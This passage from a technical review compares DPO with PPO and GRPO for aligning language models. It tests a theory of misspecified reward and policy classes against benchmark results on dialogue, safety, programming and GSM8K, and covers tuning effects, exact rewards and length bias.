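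A year later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported the reverse order. It compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming, and concluded that PPO did better on all three. Its online version of DPO works in rounds, with a reward model or a set of test programs labeling the new pairs.

| Task and model | DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
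| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model (Llama 2, 7B) | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses (Llama 2, 7B) | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety task (Llama 2, 7B) | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems (Code Llama, 34B) | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests (Code Llama, 34B) | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In the safety task, PPO used a reward model fitted to comparisons, although Shi and colleagues cite the results as a case of RLHF winning with a perfect reward signal, which would illustrate Proposition 3. Only the programming tasks had an exact reward, which was 10 points for a program that passed all the tests and 0 for any other program.

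In the dialogue results, using a reward model explains only part of PPO's lead over DPO. Online DPO also used one, and it closed 0.067 of the 0.107 gap. If online DPO and PPO used the same reward model, which seems likely, the remaining 0.040 came from differences in how they trained the policy.

The third comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), covered a wide range of datasets and tests, and also varied PPO's reward model and training prompts. According to Shi and colleagues, it used the Tulu 2 models and showed that RLHF can beat DPO when the reward model is good. A review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), concludes from the same study that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The review reports a gain of 8% from better data and 2.5% from replacing DPO with PPO.

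### Comparisons from 2026

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same code, optimizer and learning-rate schedule for every method. For DPO, the training data were pairs of the models' own answers. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value function because it scores each answer against others to the same question.

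At 0.5 billion parameters, the best version of GRPO solved 32.5% of the test problems and DPO solved 34.0%. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO solved 58.0% and DPO solved 49.1%. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. Li also tried 20 versions of the DPO loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. The changes made little difference, and no version was significantly better than the original.

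The 8.9-point lead did not carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where the models trained on GSM8K by five methods finished within 0.54 points of each other and GRPO dropped from first place to fourth. Li's explanation is that the choice of method matters most where a test rewards a particular answer format. On GSM8K, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking accepted answers in any format.

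*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-play. PPO scored higher than DPO on SmolLM-3B (4.94 to 4.70), DPO scored higher on Llama-3.2-3B (6.45 to 6.23), and the two were nearly equal on a third model (7.37 and 7.39). On each of the first two models, the lower-scoring method also scored below the untrained model.

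*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's scores to shift a policy's probabilities over a fixed set of candidate responses. On UltraFeedback, with a 410-million-parameter model and three seeds, the policy ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. The theory of Shi and colleagues motivated the method, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the result confirms it. They describe the theory's sharpest separations as stylized and point out that the comparison is uneven because only their method had a reward model. DPO's accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had learned little and was a weak baseline.

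### Any order fits some case

The four cases together allow every possible result. If PPO does better, the policy class may be wrong, or both classes may be. If DPO does better, the reward class may be wrong, or both may be. A tie is possible in all four cases. A researcher who sees a gap first and then looks for a matching case will therefore always find one, so the match is no evidence for the theory. If Xu and colleagues had found DPO ahead on dialogue, Proposition 5 could have explained that result as easily as Proposition 3 can explain the real one.

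Other theories can also explain the same results after the fact. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the difference between the preference data and the model's own responses. Their supporting proof leaves the policy class unrestricted, so misspecification plays no part in it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that a theorem about coverage "predicts" both the PPO lead that Xu and colleagues found and the near-tie in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, but this review appeared two years after both results.

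To predict a gap, researchers would need to measure each class before the comparison. For the reward class, they could label many pairs with a known reward and check how close the reward model comes to the lowest possible loss. For the policy class, they could use the earlier test of fitting DPO to different mixes of pairs. The published studies give only indirect signs of capacity, such as model size or training length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how to train a robust reward model, which both PPO and online DPO depend on.

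### Training with exact rewards

Answers to mathematics and programming tasks can often be checked automatically, so nobody has to learn a reward. In those cases, the results on wrong reward classes don't apply, and RLHF loses its advantage in estimating a simple reward from few comparisons. Only the results on policy classes still apply, and under them DPO can at best match exactly solved reinforcement learning.

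This is the only setting in which the theory predicts the direction of the gap without a measurement of capacity. Li's runs appear to belong here, with answer correctness as the reward.

| Task and model | Reinforcement learning | DPO | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 Large | lower reward at each KL divergence | higher reward | DPO |
| Introductory programming, 34B, untuned PPO | 18.0% | 34.2% (online) | DPO |
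| Introductory programming, 34B, tuned PPO | 44.4% | 34.2% (online) | PPO |
| Programming contests, 34B, tuned PPO | 22.4% | 3.2% (online) | PPO |
| GSM8K, 0.5B, best GRPO version | 32.5% | 34.0% | DPO |
| GSM8K, 0.5B, worst GRPO version | 0.15% | 34.0% | DPO |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, best GRPO version | 58.0% | 49.1% | GRPO |

DPO leads in four of the seven rows. Part of this lead could come from the measure, because a pass rate does not include the KL penalty and DPO may have moved further from the reference policy. But that does not explain the second row, where the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems before PPO and 18.0% after it. An exact solution with the true reward never earns less than the reference policy on the training problems. Li set the KL penalty to zero, so the GRPO runs optimized accuracy alone.

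These failures show that the policy stage often misses its optimum by more than the gaps researchers want to explain. The rows in which reinforcement learning leads are therefore also hard to interpret, because DPO may have missed its own optimum there.

Exact rewards also complicate the comparison because they produce labels without noise. A checker always prefers the correct answer, so DPO has no finite solution, just as when each pair has a single label. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, let A be a correct answer that earns 1 point and B a wrong one that earns 0. Reinforcement learning gives A 40.5% of the time, while DPO trained to the limit always gives A. DPO therefore has higher accuracy (100% against 40.5%) but lower regularized value (−0.61 against 0.295), although both policy classes are correct. If A earns 10 points instead, the exact RL policy gives A 99.98% of the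 time and the difference nearly disappears.

DPO also trained on programs that the starting model had not written. In the programming task, Xu and colleagues drew five programs per problem from the starting model, and if all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The 34-billion-parameter model solved only 10.1% of the test problems at the middle level of difficulty within five attempts. If the training problems were as hard for it, about nine in ten of the preferred programs at that level came from the dataset. When the policy class is wrong, such a mix can change DPO's result, as the examples with unbalanced pairs showed. For the contests, ordinary DPO trained only on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and the resulting model wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

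If a limited policy class were the main reason for reinforcement learning's lead, the lead should eventually shrink as models grow. On introductory problems, tuned PPO led online DPO by 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 3.4 at 13 billion and 10.2 at 34 billion. On the hardest problems, the lead rose from 1.1 to 1.8 to 5.4 points. In Li's experiments, it went from −1.5 to 8.9 points as the model tripled in size. These results are only weak evidence against the explanation, because size is a rough measure of capacity and Li tested the smaller model without worked examples in the prompt and the larger one with eight.

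### What the theorems leave out

The propositions compare exact solutions, so they leave out how well each method is tuned. Xu and colleagues measured how much tuning matters for PPO by adding three changes in turn. They normalized the advantages (estimates of how much better an output did than expected), enlarged the batch from 64, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. The table gives the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts:

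| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Online DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, untuned | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| with normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| and a large batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| and a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The first two changes raise the introductory score by 24.3 points without changing the reward, the policy class or the objective. By comparison, PPO's final lead over online DPO is 10.2 points. The third change does change the objective, because a penalty for moving away from a moving reference is weaker than one for moving away from a fixed reference. Tuning mattered much less on dialogue, where untuned PPO already scored 0.706 against DPO's 0.611.

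DPO's results also depend on training choices. In the safety task, Xu and colleagues first got 55.4% safe responses from DPO, compared with 99.5% from PPO. DPO reached the 95.8% in the earlier table after they trained the starting model on safe responses and removed all pairs whose two responses had the same safety label. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe also made DPO lose most of its helpfulness, because it had learned helpfulness from those pairs.

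The methods also often learn from different information. Reward models often learn from a wider range of comparisons, and PPO can train on prompts that have no human labels. This additional information doesn't always decide the result, since DPO did better in the summarization test of Rafailov and colleagues even though PPO had such prompts. But when PPO does lead under these conditions, the data may explain more of the lead than the model classes do.

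The results only partly explain the effects of errors in the learned reward. Propositions 5, 8 and 9 assume that RLHF exploits a wrong reward completely, so they are pessimistic about a run that stops early. They do not describe how the damage grows during training, or what happens when the reward model is wrong only about responses missing from the comparisons. DPO may also over-optimize its implicit reward. Its win rate on dialogue fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues ask whether over-optimization was the cause.

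Response length can produce a gap between DPO and two-stage RLHF even when their models have equal capacity. If a policy makes every token 1% more likely, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward rises by about 0.1 for a 100-token answer and about 0.5 for a 500-token answer. DPO can fit many comparisons this way if people tend to prefer longer answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as especially prone to length bias and to overfitting noisy labels. It attributes the length bias to the reference model assigning long answers a lower perplexity. This seems backwards, because lower perplexity means higher probability, which makes the log ratio smaller. The survey attributes the overfitting to the lack of a reward model to smooth the noise, but a reward model from an equally rich class fits the same noise.

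The theorems describe exact solutions, so they don't show how DPO's policy changes during training or where an unfinished run stands. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so training can lower the probability of the preferred response as long as it lowers that of the rejected one by a larger factor. Song and colleagues show that this can be the right behaviour. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 2, the reference policy is uniform, $\beta = 1$, and people compare only the first two. If the policy is built on the correct assumption that reward is proportional to a known feature, these comparisons imply that the third response is better still. Training then gives the three responses their optimal probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%, so the preferred response falls from 33% to 24%. Without a feature that links the responses, the comparisons don't determine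 where the lost probability goes, and it can go to a bad response. A fall in the preferred response's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that DPO has failed.

### Where each gap belongs

A gap counts as explained here if the researchers knew which model class was misspecified, gave both methods the same information, and got close enough to each method's optimum for the theory to apply. No published gap meets these conditions.

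| Gap | Case proposed by Shi and colleagues | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: DPO ahead of PPO | Reward class wrong, or both wrong | Compatible but untested |
| Film reviews: DPO ahead of PPO on the true reward | The same | Outside the theory |
| Dialogue and safety: PPO ahead of DPO | Policy class wrong | Compatible but untested |
| Programming: tuned PPO ahead of online DPO | Policy class wrong | Compatible but untested |
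| Programming: untuned PPO behind online DPO | None | Outside the theory |
| Tulu 2 models: PPO ahead of DPO | Policy class wrong, or both wrong | Compatible but untested |
| GSM8K, 1.5B: GRPO ahead of DPO | None | Compatible but untested |
| GSM8K, 0.5B: GRPO behind DPO | None | Outside the theory |
| Average scores on three small models: order varies | None | Compatible with any case |

The theory does not explain the gaps in which a method trained on the exact reward did worse than DPO. The cause must be the optimizer or generalization from training problems to test problems, both of which the propositions assume away.

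The theory comes closest to explaining the programming result with tuned PPO, because it correctly predicted the direction of the gap. It does not explain the gap's size. Noise-free labels, preferred programs from outside the model, and the choice of tuning could each produce a ten-point lead, and the experiment varied only the tuning.
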